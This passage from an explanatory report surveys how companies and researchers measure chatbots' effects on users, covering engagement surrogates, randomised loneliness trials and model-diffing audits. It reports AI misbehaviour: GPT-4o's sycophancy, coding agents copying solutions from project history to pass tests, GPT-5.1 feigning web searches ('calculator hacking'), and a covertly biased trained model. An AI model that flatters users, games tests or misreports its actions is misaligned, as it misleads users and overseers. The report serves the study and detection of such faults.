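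Meta also predicts engagement before any user sees a new version, because it has more candidate models than it can test on users. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained to estimate how likely a user is to start a new session within six hours. Each candidate answers 4,832 fixed prompts, and the classifier scores the answers. A formula fitted to past experiments then converts the scores into a prediction of engagement over several days. In eight later experiments, the method made 75 firm predictions. Fifty-eight were right, and the other 17 concerned differences too small for the experiments to detect.

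Li and colleagues write that "engagement is not user welfare", because a person may return within six hours either because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't. They say their predictions should help decide which versions to test but should never decide which to launch.

If a company tests only versions that score well on predicted engagement, it might never test one that solves people's problems faster and so gives them less reason to return. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could also discard a version that helps an underrepresented group, without any of their measures showing the loss. The tested versions may all encourage the same unhealthy habits, and comparing them with one another would not reveal this harm.

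### Short tests and slow outcomes

A seven-day test can't directly measure what happens over six months, so companies use a *surrogate*, a short-term measure that stands in for a slow outcome. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what companies know about surrogates, drawn from a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments last from three days to three months. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 of them a year, so they are reluctant to make each one longer.

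The usual surrogate is an early measurement of the outcome, such as days of use this week instead of over six months. The experts found this hard to improve on. In a review of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft could find no experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

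This is reassuring, but Sigerson and colleagues add that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies also tend to stop tests early when the results look bad, so they have fewer long records of harmful changes. And some changes do reverse, especially those that affect the quality of what people see:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
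| Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking for a random group | Most activity measures were up after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube gave "trashy" videos a lower ranking | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and increased after three months |

In each case, low-quality material held people's attention for a while and then put them off. Flattery may well work the same way. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

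A longer test would have helped only if people grew tired of the flattery and left. The long-term outcomes that Sigerson and colleagues discuss are business ones, such as how many people still use a service every day after six months. Those people will include anyone who has become dependent on a chatbot, so even a surrogate metric that perfectly predicted long-term use would count a dependent person as a success.

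A company could instead use engagement as a surrogate for well-being, but it would need to know how the two are related, and the evidence is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of companion chatbots and found that sustained heavier use was associated with slightly lower well-being later. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) followed people for their first four weeks with Ash, a mental health support chatbot. Those who used it on more days were doing somewhat better at the end, after adjusting for how they were doing at the start. Neither study assigned use at random. Lonely people may turn to companions more, and people who are getting better may find it easier to keep using Ash. But a company clearly can't assume that an extra day of use is either good or bad for people.

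Even a well-established relationship may not hold after a company changes its product. Suppose that in past updates, each extra satisfying conversation per week lowered loneliness by 0.1 points. A new version adds two such conversations, so the company expects loneliness to fall by 0.2 points. But the new version also leads people to cancel evenings with friends, which raises loneliness by 0.5 points, so loneliness actually rises by 0.3. The company's prediction would have been right only if the new version had affected loneliness through satisfying conversations alone. Statisticians use the term *surrogate paradox* for cases like this, where a surrogate (here, satisfying conversations) predicts the wrong direction for the long-term effect.

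The risk grows when people start optimizing for the surrogate. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts engagement on day 60. OpenAI did something similar when it trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few would be very valuable. For a chatbot, that would mean keeping some randomly chosen users on the old version for months. Tribbia (2026) writes in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* that many companies are unwilling to do this because old models cost money to maintain and customers end up with different products. Once everyone has the new version, its effects are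 hard to separate from those of the advertising and press coverage that came with it. Tribbia, who works at Google, suggests comparing people who use the same version for different tasks, since an update may improve coding more than creative writing. In simulated data, this method recovered 81–88% of the true effect. But it needs a quality score for each task beforehand, so it is better suited to measuring the benefits of known improvements than to finding unknown harms.

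### Experiments without consent

People often don't know they are in these tests. In April 2026, Anthropic showed some users a pricing page on which its $20-a-month plan no longer included the coding tool Claude Code. The company's head of growth later said this was a test on around 2% of new sign-ups (Fortune, 2026).

University researchers who experiment on people normally need their informed consent and the approval of an ethics board. A company running an A/B test usually needs neither. Linnet Taylor objects to this in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*. Medicine adopted rules for research on people after the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis. Taylor argues that generative AI is now the subject of constant experiments on the public, with no formal procedure for considering the possible harm. Such scrutiny as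 there is tends to come late. In June 2026, more than a year after the GPT-4o update, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). ("Reports of harm, and who holds the counts needed to read them" discusses outsiders' access to company data.)

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer gave the best-known reply, writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015). She argues that a company that releases an untested product to everyone is also experimenting on people without their consent, but learns much less because it has no control group. Meyer calls the tendency to object only to the controlled version the "A/B illusion", and concludes that running the test is sometimes the more ethical choice.

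There is some evidence that people have this double standard. Meyer and her colleagues asked people to judge stories about leaders who tried out new policies. Many participants complained that nobody had asked for consent when the leader ran an A/B test, but fewer than 1% did when the leader imposed one of the same untested policies on everyone, Nautilus reports. However, in *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) found a problem in the statistical analysis, and correcting it removed the aversion to experiments in all seven stories they tested. They think people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike the worst policy in it. Meyer's ethical argument doesn't depend on how common the double standard is.

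Uncontrolled changes can be hard to learn from. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, each affecting a different part of its traffic on a different schedule. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users described very different symptoms as a result. If a company chooses at random who gets each change and logs their assignments, it can compare people with and without the change instead of inferring the cause from complaints.

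Meyer's reply is strongest when a test can reveal harm and the company will act on what it finds. OpenAI's test of HH exposed far fewer people than the launch did, which counts in its favour. But OpenAI exposed those people to a risk to learn which version was more popular, and everyone else got the harmful version anyway. Meyer also compares a secret test only with an untested release, and gives no reason why a company shouldn't tell people about a test or ask for volunteers.

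After the rollback, OpenAI said it might add a testing phase that users could choose to join. A company could assign these volunteers to versions at random, which would make the comparison fair. But volunteers may be more enthusiastic and less vulnerable than other users, so a version that is safe for them might not be safe for everyone.

Volunteers can also agree to answer questions about their lives and share their medical records. A company can count clicks and thumbs-ups without asking anybody, but it usually needs consent to measure the outcomes most likely to reveal an unexpected harm. With about 35,000 volunteers on each version, a company could detect the doubling of psychosis and mania described above, if volunteers were as prone to these conditions as other users and the harm appeared during follow-up.

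## Independent randomised trials of chatbot use

University researchers have already recruited volunteers like these, assigned them at random and asked about their moods, friendships and loneliness. Outside researchers rarely get to change a company's product, but they can ask people to stop using it, which lets them compare having an AI assistant with having none.

### Giving up AI for two weeks

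In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. All participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT history, which also shows conversations on other devices.

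The one-day group was in effect the group that kept using AI. Zhao and colleagues had its members stop for a day, instead of not at all, so that participants would be less likely to drop out or to guess what answers the researchers wanted.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). This small effect would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The 14-day group also met people in person more often and reported more social support. Mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

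The researchers publicly registered their predictions about loneliness and mood before the trial. They controlled the false discovery rate for their other well-being measures and for social outcomes, but did not correct the two main predictions for multiple testing. A Bonferroni correction for those two would raise the p-value for loneliness from 0.028 to 0.056. The researchers had also planned to compare only the first and last surveys, but used all five. An analysis closer to the original plan gave effects of similar size. The result is still credible, but weaker evidence than a single planned test with p = 0.03 would be.

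At the end, participants described in their own words how their social lives had changed. In the 14-day group, about 42% of answers described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% were negative or mixed. In about 8%, people mentioned turning to others for something they would normally have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. This suggests that chatbots affect people's social lives by replacing small conversations that they hadn't thought of as social. The comparison of loneliness scores would have been just as valid if nobody had thought of this mechanism.

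Written answers can also bring up effects that the questionnaire left out. But Zhao and colleagues analysed them only for the 14-day group, so we don't know what the one-day group would have written. It would be better to ask both groups the same open question, have someone who doesn't know who was in which group sort the answers into themes, and compare how often each theme appears. Researchers could then compare outcomes without having to name them beforehand.

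### What a no-AI arm can and can't show

If every assistant replaces the same small conversations, an A/B test between two of them will show no difference because both groups are harmed equally. The deactivation trial could detect this harm because one group had no assistant.

For the same reason, the trial can't show that ChatGPT in particular, or a feature such as memory, caused the loneliness. That would take at least three groups, with one using assistant A, one using assistant B and one using neither.

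Participants in a no-AI arm also know they have given up chatbots, whereas people in an A/B test usually don't know which version they have. That knowledge may make them feel they ought to report a fuller social life. Those who complied for 14 days also received a bonus of $80, compared with $5.71 for one day, and the extra money might have improved some participants' mood.

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The group assigned to daily conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. The researchers had listed all these outcomes in a public registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), before the trial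 began.

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those assigned to the daily conversations found them pleasant. That makes it less likely that they were reporting annoyance at a daily chore. People in both countries may still have expected chatbots to be isolating and answered accordingly, though expectations seem less likely to affect a count of dinners. The French control group could keep using AI, so this trial measured the effect of more personal conversations, not of AI as a whole.

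Other trials have found no harm, or a benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Those who texted a fellow student became less lonely, while those who talked to a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote a one-sentence diary entry each day. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster over a semester among people given an AI intervention than among those without it. Because it fell in both groups, researchers without a control group would have attributed the whole decline to the AI.

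### Making a chatbot friendlier

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied a single trait of Meta's Llama 3.1 chatbot, its tendency to act like a friend by joking, displaying emotion and talking about itself. They used a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in some direction. By adding or subtracting different amounts of the vector, they made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them in conversation.

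About 2,000 British adults talked to their assigned version of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial used a factorial design that also randomised whether they discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

The registered main test compared the warm versions with the cold ones. Kirk and colleagues grouped related outcomes and limited the false discovery rate within each group. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, so a test that lasted a few days would have recorded mainly the early appeal. Yet people with the warm versions were sadder when each week's conversations ended, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given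 a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person came to like the chatbot less while missing it more.

Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which is consistent with only a very small average effect in either direction. To the researchers' surprise, people who spent the month discussing personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.03 after correction).

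The researchers found this difference only because they had measured emotional health. User reports and enjoyment ratings would probably have missed it. Participants had a "Report Harm" button in every conversation but used it only for technical problems, and 93% agreed that they had enjoyed the study.

It isn't clear that the personal conversations did any harm, though, because everyone in the trial used the chatbot. The closest substitute for a no-AI group was a separate study, in which 1,506 people talked to the chatbot once and answered questions again about a month later. Compared with them, people who had discussed policy for four weeks had better emotional health, and people who had discussed personal matters had about the same. The personal conversations may therefore have simply failed to help. But people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so this comparison is less reliable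 than the ones within the trial.

The steering vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. On a sycophancy test, the model scored 37% when pushed strongly towards coldness and 89% when pushed strongly towards warmth, though both pushes were stronger than any used in the trial. The trial can therefore show the effects of the vector, but not how much of them came from friendliness and how much from flattery.

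### When no version looks worse

The third trial was a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, and four of its eleven authors worked at OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. One third used text, one third a neutral voice and one third a more expressive voice. The trial also randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. It measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

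None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Fang and colleagues had released a first version of the paper in March 2025, and this conclusion replaced its main findings. Correcting for multiple testing would not change the conclusion, since a correction only makes significance harder to reach.

The trial does not show that the chatbots were harmless, because it had no group without AI. Every participant used ChatGPT daily, so the trial could not detect a harm common to all of them. With about 327 people in each third of the sample, it could also easily have missed a difference as small as the one in the deactivation trial.

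Participants who chose to use the chatbot more than required did worse, whichever condition they were assigned to. This is the paper's most worrying finding, but also the one for which random assignment doesn't establish cause, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

A second team later found an effect in the same trial on an outcome outside the original four. Before and after the 28 days, participants had said whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report that preferences moved from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. This finding needs other support because it comes from a later analysis, and Shi and colleagues provide some from two experiments in which people described an emotional experience to either a chatbot or a stranger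 for five minutes. Afterwards, 70% of those assigned to the chatbot said they would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of those assigned to the stranger.

Whether this is a harm is debatable, since a chatbot may benefit someone who has nobody to confide in but may not benefit someone who stops confiding in friends.

### Small samples

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run experiments on how access to AI changes people's performance at a task. The 16 experiments they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

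For an average score such as loneliness, the smallest effect that a trial with N people in two equal arms will detect 80% of the time is approximately

(z₁ + z₂) × √(4/N)

measured in standard deviations, where z₁ and z₂ are the same quantities as in the earlier formula for rare events. For trials as large as those above, this gives:

| People in the trial | Smallest effect, one outcome | Smallest effect, 1,000 outcomes |
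|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| 625 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 2,028 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 12,365 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The last column uses a Bonferroni correction. Dropout makes the real figures worse, while surveying people several times, as Zhao and colleagues did, makes them better. With a trial as large as the French one, researchers could search 1,000 outcomes for average effects about as small as the fall in loneliness in the deactivation trial. None of these trials is large enough to study rare harms such as psychosis, because that takes tens of thousands of people in each arm.

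Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3 and found one of 0.10. Their p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. An estimate below about 0.09 would not have been significant, so if the true effect is 0.05, the trial could have detected it only by overestimating it.

### Dropout, short trials and old models

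In the deactivation trial, 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, perhaps because the one-day group had less money at stake. For dropout alone to produce the result, the extra people who left the one-day group would have had to end up about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, after adjusting for initial loneliness. That's a large difference, so dropout probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though it could explain some of it. Dropout was less of a problem in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where about 91% of the people who began talking to their chatbot reached the end, with no difference between arms.

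The sample was also unusual from the start because Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The people most attached to their chatbots may well have refused.

The deactivation trial kept people off AI for only two weeks, and the French trial, the MIT trial and Kirk and colleagues' trial each lasted about four. Longer use may matter. In the deactivation trial, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily hours of use made no difference. But early adopters differ from latecomers in many ways. Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, larger than before, though the increase could easily be chance. The 14-day group may have kept up its new social habits, and it reported using AI less than the other group. However, usage records from the 326 people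 who shared them showed no significant difference, and only 442 of the original 625 participants answered the follow-up survey.

Products also change faster than researchers can publish. Kirk and colleagues ran their trial between April and June 2025 and released the paper in December. They could keep the chatbot fixed because they used Llama 3.1, which anyone can download and run, but it was already far smaller than the leading models. Participants in the deactivation trial used whatever version of ChatGPT OpenAI offered at the time, which is more realistic but harder to repeat. That trial's result may still hold for longer, because people can ask a chatbot for a recipe instead of asking their mother, whichever model answers.

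Paskov and colleagues collect remedies for several of these problems. One is for researchers to agree on standard control groups. The trials here used different ones, including a day without AI, a single conversation, a diary and people's usual habits, which makes their results hard to combine. Another is to even out participants' skill with AI. This makes sense when measuring how much AI helps people, but seems a poor idea when looking for harm, since inexperienced users may be the ones who get hurt. Researchers can also block AI for participants who are meant to avoid it. The browser extension did this only partly, and 19% of the people in the 14-day group who finished the trial broke the rules at least once. This probably made the measured effect smaller than the real one.

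Paskov and colleagues list *versioned snapshots*, copies of a model that stay the same throughout a study, as a way to deal with changing models. Researchers can make their own copy of an open model such as Llama, but for ChatGPT they would need OpenAI to keep an old version running until the trial ends.

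## Comparing what AI systems say and do across deployment records

Researchers never see how the same volunteer would have fared with a different chatbot. But anyone who can run two models can send both the same message and compare the replies, within hours and before either model is released. Researchers use such comparisons to look for changes that nobody thought to test for. *Model diffing* is an automated search for systematic differences in behaviour between two models.

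### Having a language model list the differences

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a method that needs only prompts and replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. It has five steps:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
2. For each prompt, another language model reads the two replies and lists how they differ.
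3. Software turns each listed difference into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar ones into clusters.
4. A language model summarises each cluster as a single hypothesis, such as "uses tables to present organized and structured information".
5. The method assigns the behaviour to whichever model showed it in most of the cluster's examples.

Kempf and colleagues then check each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A language model acting as judge decides whether the behaviour applies more to model A's reply, more to model B's, or to neither. This gives two scores:

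frequency = (prompts where the behaviour appears) / (all prompts)

accuracy = (prompts where the hypothesis names the right model) / (prompts where the behaviour appears)

Accuracy and frequency can differ widely. In one test, the researchers compared a small Qwen model with a copy trained on risky financial advice. The method produced the hypothesis that the copy gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, which had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. Sorting by frequency could easily have ranked it below less important findings, such as the copy's much shorter replies, which averaged 68 tokens (word fragments) compared with 496 for the original.

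The method failed a second test, on a model trained to assume silently that its user was a woman. It detected that the retrained model wrote shorter replies and made more factual errors, but it did not detect the assumption. Kempf and colleagues checked the replies to these prompts and found that the assumption never appeared in them.

They also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented changes. The newer version put tables in 13.9% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%.

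A search like this tests many hypotheses, so Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) limit the false discovery rate to 5% in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their judge reads one new reply at a time, without being told which model wrote it, and scores how well the reply fits each side of the hypothesis. To test the method, they secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personalities. The method identified the personality in every run and cost about 9 cents per hypothesis.

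The researchers then used their method on a version of Llama 3 in which they had altered ten stored facts. A standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change. The new method showed that the altered model kept bringing up Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and was more likely to justify harm or deception. One of the ten facts concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, which may explain the references to these places. A list of harms to test for would probably not have included them.

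The method's findings depend heavily on the prompts. Pope and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of 135 hypotheses passed when the prompts were about personality and values, but about 10 of 50 passed when the prompts asked the model to complete factual statements, because the model had become vaguer and less accurate. Choosing prompts is therefore much like choosing which outcomes to measure in a trial. The method can also easily miss rare behaviour. Something that one model does in 1 of every 10,000 replies has only about a 10% chance of appearing even once in 1,000 prompts, and one example is too few to form a cluster.

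### Looking inside the models

Another approach uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as legal language. A separate "reader" model reads both sets of replies, and the sparse autoencoder finds the reader's features that are active more often for one set. Kempf and colleagues compared this approach with their own simpler method, and the two did about equally well on frequency and accuracy. The sparse autoencoder approach tended to describe smaller details. For example, where the simpler method reported more tables, the sparse autoencoder approach reported more of the vertical bars and hyphens that make up a table.

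A *crosscoder* works on the internal activity of the compared models themselves, so it requires access that outsiders rarely have to commercial systems. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features from which it can reconstruct the activity of either. Each feature has a list of numbers, or vector, for model A (d_A) and another for model B (d_B). Their lengths show how far the feature belongs to A:

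A's share = |d_A| / (|d_A| + |d_B|)

A share near 1 means the feature belongs only to A, and a share near 0.5 means both models have it. Ordinary crosscoders rarely find features that only one model has, because their training rewards features that help reconstruct both. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserved 5% of the dictionary (6,554 of 131,072 features) for each model.

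Researchers found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in a Qwen model and one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model. Earlier research had led them to expect features like these, but they were surprised to find one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns.

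However, most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to a single model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In artificial data where Jiralerspong and Bricken knew the right answers, reserving space helped them find more of the real differences but generally produced more false ones too. They consider this worthwhile for safety work, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. The results also vary between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs with the same settings, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, adds that further training can change how a model represents an old concept, making the concept look new, and advises treating any supposedly exclusive feature as a hypothesis.

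Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release. This is plausible, but the update was a retrained version of an existing model, and they had trouble with such comparisons in their early experiments. Comparing the two versions' replies might have worked better.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two language models on the same existing text rather than on text they write. It records the probability each model gives to every word before seeing it. A sparse autoencoder uses these probabilities, along with 768 numbers describing each word's context, to group words that one model consistently predicts better. Another language model labels the groups, and Tjuatja and Neubig correct bad labels or discard groups that make no sense.

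Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two families of open models, had almost the same average score for predicting words, yet comparing them produced more distinct groups than any other comparison. Nearly all the differences were trivial. For instance, Llama was better at predicting tabs and quotation marks, and OLMo at commas. Tjuatja and Neubig checked whether these differences also appear in what the models write by testing eight predictions about how often each model would produce a particular string. Six were correct.

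Probabilities may also reveal changes that never appear in a reply, such as the assumption about the user's sex. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that small shifts in these probabilities can reveal the purpose of a model's retraining, even when the text is unrelated to it. But when Kempf and colleagues tried a method based on such probabilities, it mostly found formatting.

### Comparing what agents do

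AI agents also run commands, search files and edit documents, and the records of these actions are far too long for anyone to read in full. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that picks out the actions most worth reading by comparing groups, which can be different models doing the same task or one model doing different tasks.

A language model first summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summaries leave out names of files and projects, so that two agents doing the same thing in different projects get nearly the same summary. The tool then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together, and calculates for each point

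difference = density of this group − average density of the other groups

The tool colours the map red where a group is unusually dense, and a person clicks on the red areas to read the actions there. It can also produce a reading list that favours red areas but includes actions from across the map. It never labels an action as misbehaviour.

Zhong and colleagues tried it on more than 63,000 actions from coding tests. In one test, they discovered that agents were looking up the solution in the project's saved history instead of writing it. Once the organisers removed the history, the scores of five models fell, one of them from 50% to 19%. In the other two tests, the tool found cheating that researchers already knew about. The table shows how many actions a person would have to read, on average, before reaching the first clear case:

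| Test | With Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 (new discovery) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Hodoscope cut the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random sampling. The middle column shows the results when the tool favours whatever the group does most. These results suggest that comparing groups explains the reduction in only one of the three tests. In the other two, the cheating formed such a dense cluster that looking at one group alone worked almost as well.

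These figures also measure only how quickly a reader finds cheating that the researchers could already recognise, not how much the tool missed. Zhong and colleagues say the tool can miss behaviour that occurs in only a few records, and that it loses much of its advantage when every group misbehaves equally often. "What a difference between deployments proves when nobody knows the mechanism" describes the same difficulty in detecting shared faults.

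### Starting from unhappy users

The methods described so far don't use people's reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses those reactions to find unknown failures. AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse, using only conversations from users whose settings allow it. They then consider whether ChatGPT did something that might explain the change, and group the problems they find into themes.

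Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. This signal is useful but fairly weak. If 1 in 100 other conversations contained a violation, 98 in 100 of these conversations would contain none. Finding violations therefore depends mostly on the models that judge the conversations, and better models make better judges. GPT-5 was more accurate than OpenAI's earlier models o3 and o1.

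Some of the failures would be hard to find any other way. One user made an ambiguous request for a short program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without a backup. The code might have looked fine to anyone checking it, and the failure was discovered only because the user ran it and came back to complain. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same question instead of getting on with the task, though each reply was harmless by itself.

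The judges also compared models using only the conversations. They found that GPT-5's responses were less colloquial than GPT-4o's but contained fewer untruths, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. These findings matched what users and OpenAI had already said about the models. But different people may have used each model for different things, which could confound the comparisons.

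The larger problem is that the search starts with conversations in which the user was upset, so it can miss failures that please the user. Someone whose chatbot wrongly tells them that they have made a great scientific discovery, for example, is likely to be delighted. Sheahan reports that the judges found some failures that users hadn't noticed, but only in conversations where something had already upset the user.

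### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI can avoid the confounding by giving both models the same conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut real ChatGPT conversations off after one of the user's messages and have an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. AI graders then count how often known kinds occur, and the researchers repeat the count on live conversations after release to check their forecasts.

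The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The replays also seem hard for models to distinguish from live conversations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of live conversations and nearly all conventional tests.

The best evidence that a replay can reveal an unpredicted fault is "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI's audit would have caught this before release, but the researchers ran it afterwards, when they already knew about the problem. It was also the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in these conversations, so it is weak evidence of how many other kinds the audit would catch.

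The forecasts varied in accuracy. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in 7. But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies for calculator hacking, which had a true rate of 35.2.

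Most of the largest errors arose because the replay didn't fully reproduce live conditions. Even when Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, some rates differed from the live ones. A company that compares a new model's replayed replies with an old model's live ones could mistake a flaw in the replay for a difference between the models, so replaying both would be safer.

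OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The method is also harder for outsiders to use because, as OpenAI notes in a companion article, they generally can't see real conversations. With the public WildChat dataset instead of recent ChatGPT conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

A replay also ends after one reply, because nobody knows what the user would have written next. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. But they were forecasting bad replies, and harm may build up over weeks of conversation without any single reply looking bad.

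### From a difference to a harm

Most of the differences in this section are harmless, so researchers need a way to decide which ones matter. Zhong and colleagues leave this to a person. Kempf and colleagues have language models rate how interesting each hypothesis is. Jiralerspong and Bricken had Anthropic's Claude flag features related to a list of concerns that included discrimination, censorship, deception, violence and a catch-all category. OpenAI's judges can refer to the Model Spec. Researchers who searched without a list of harms often used one afterward to sort the results.

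This is still better than starting with a list, because the judge has an actual behaviour to consider. But judges can fail to recognise a problem even when they are shown it. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking up the answer in a project's history, the model called this "a routine investigation step" until they gave it a report explaining the trick. Giving judges examples of cheating improved two weaker judges but reduced the share of cheating that the strongest one caught from 86% to 58%, with false alarms held at 5%.

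The text of a conversation often doesn't show whether a reply helped or harmed the user. Much shorter replies may suit someone who wants a quick fact but endanger someone who needs a warning about their medicine. Researchers have rated the safety of replies in real health conversations, as "Comparisons without random assignment" discusses, but these ratings don't record whether the patient followed the advice or what happened next. The spreadsheet user came back to complain, but someone who loses a job or a marriage after taking a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

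A company can still use differences in text to decide what to measure in people's lives. Suppose a comparison of replies shows that a new version sides with the user more often in family arguments. The company can then run an A/B test and ask people in both arms whether they have fallen out with a relative. It chose this outcome from the comparison, so nobody had to think of family arguments beforehand. Testing for it alone takes far fewer users than searching through many outcomes.

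Comparing deployment records won't work when the harm doesn't depend on anything unusual in the replies. If someone asks a chatbot for a recipe instead of phoning a relative, the record shows a satisfied user but not that the chat replaced a phone call.

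## Comparisons without random assignment

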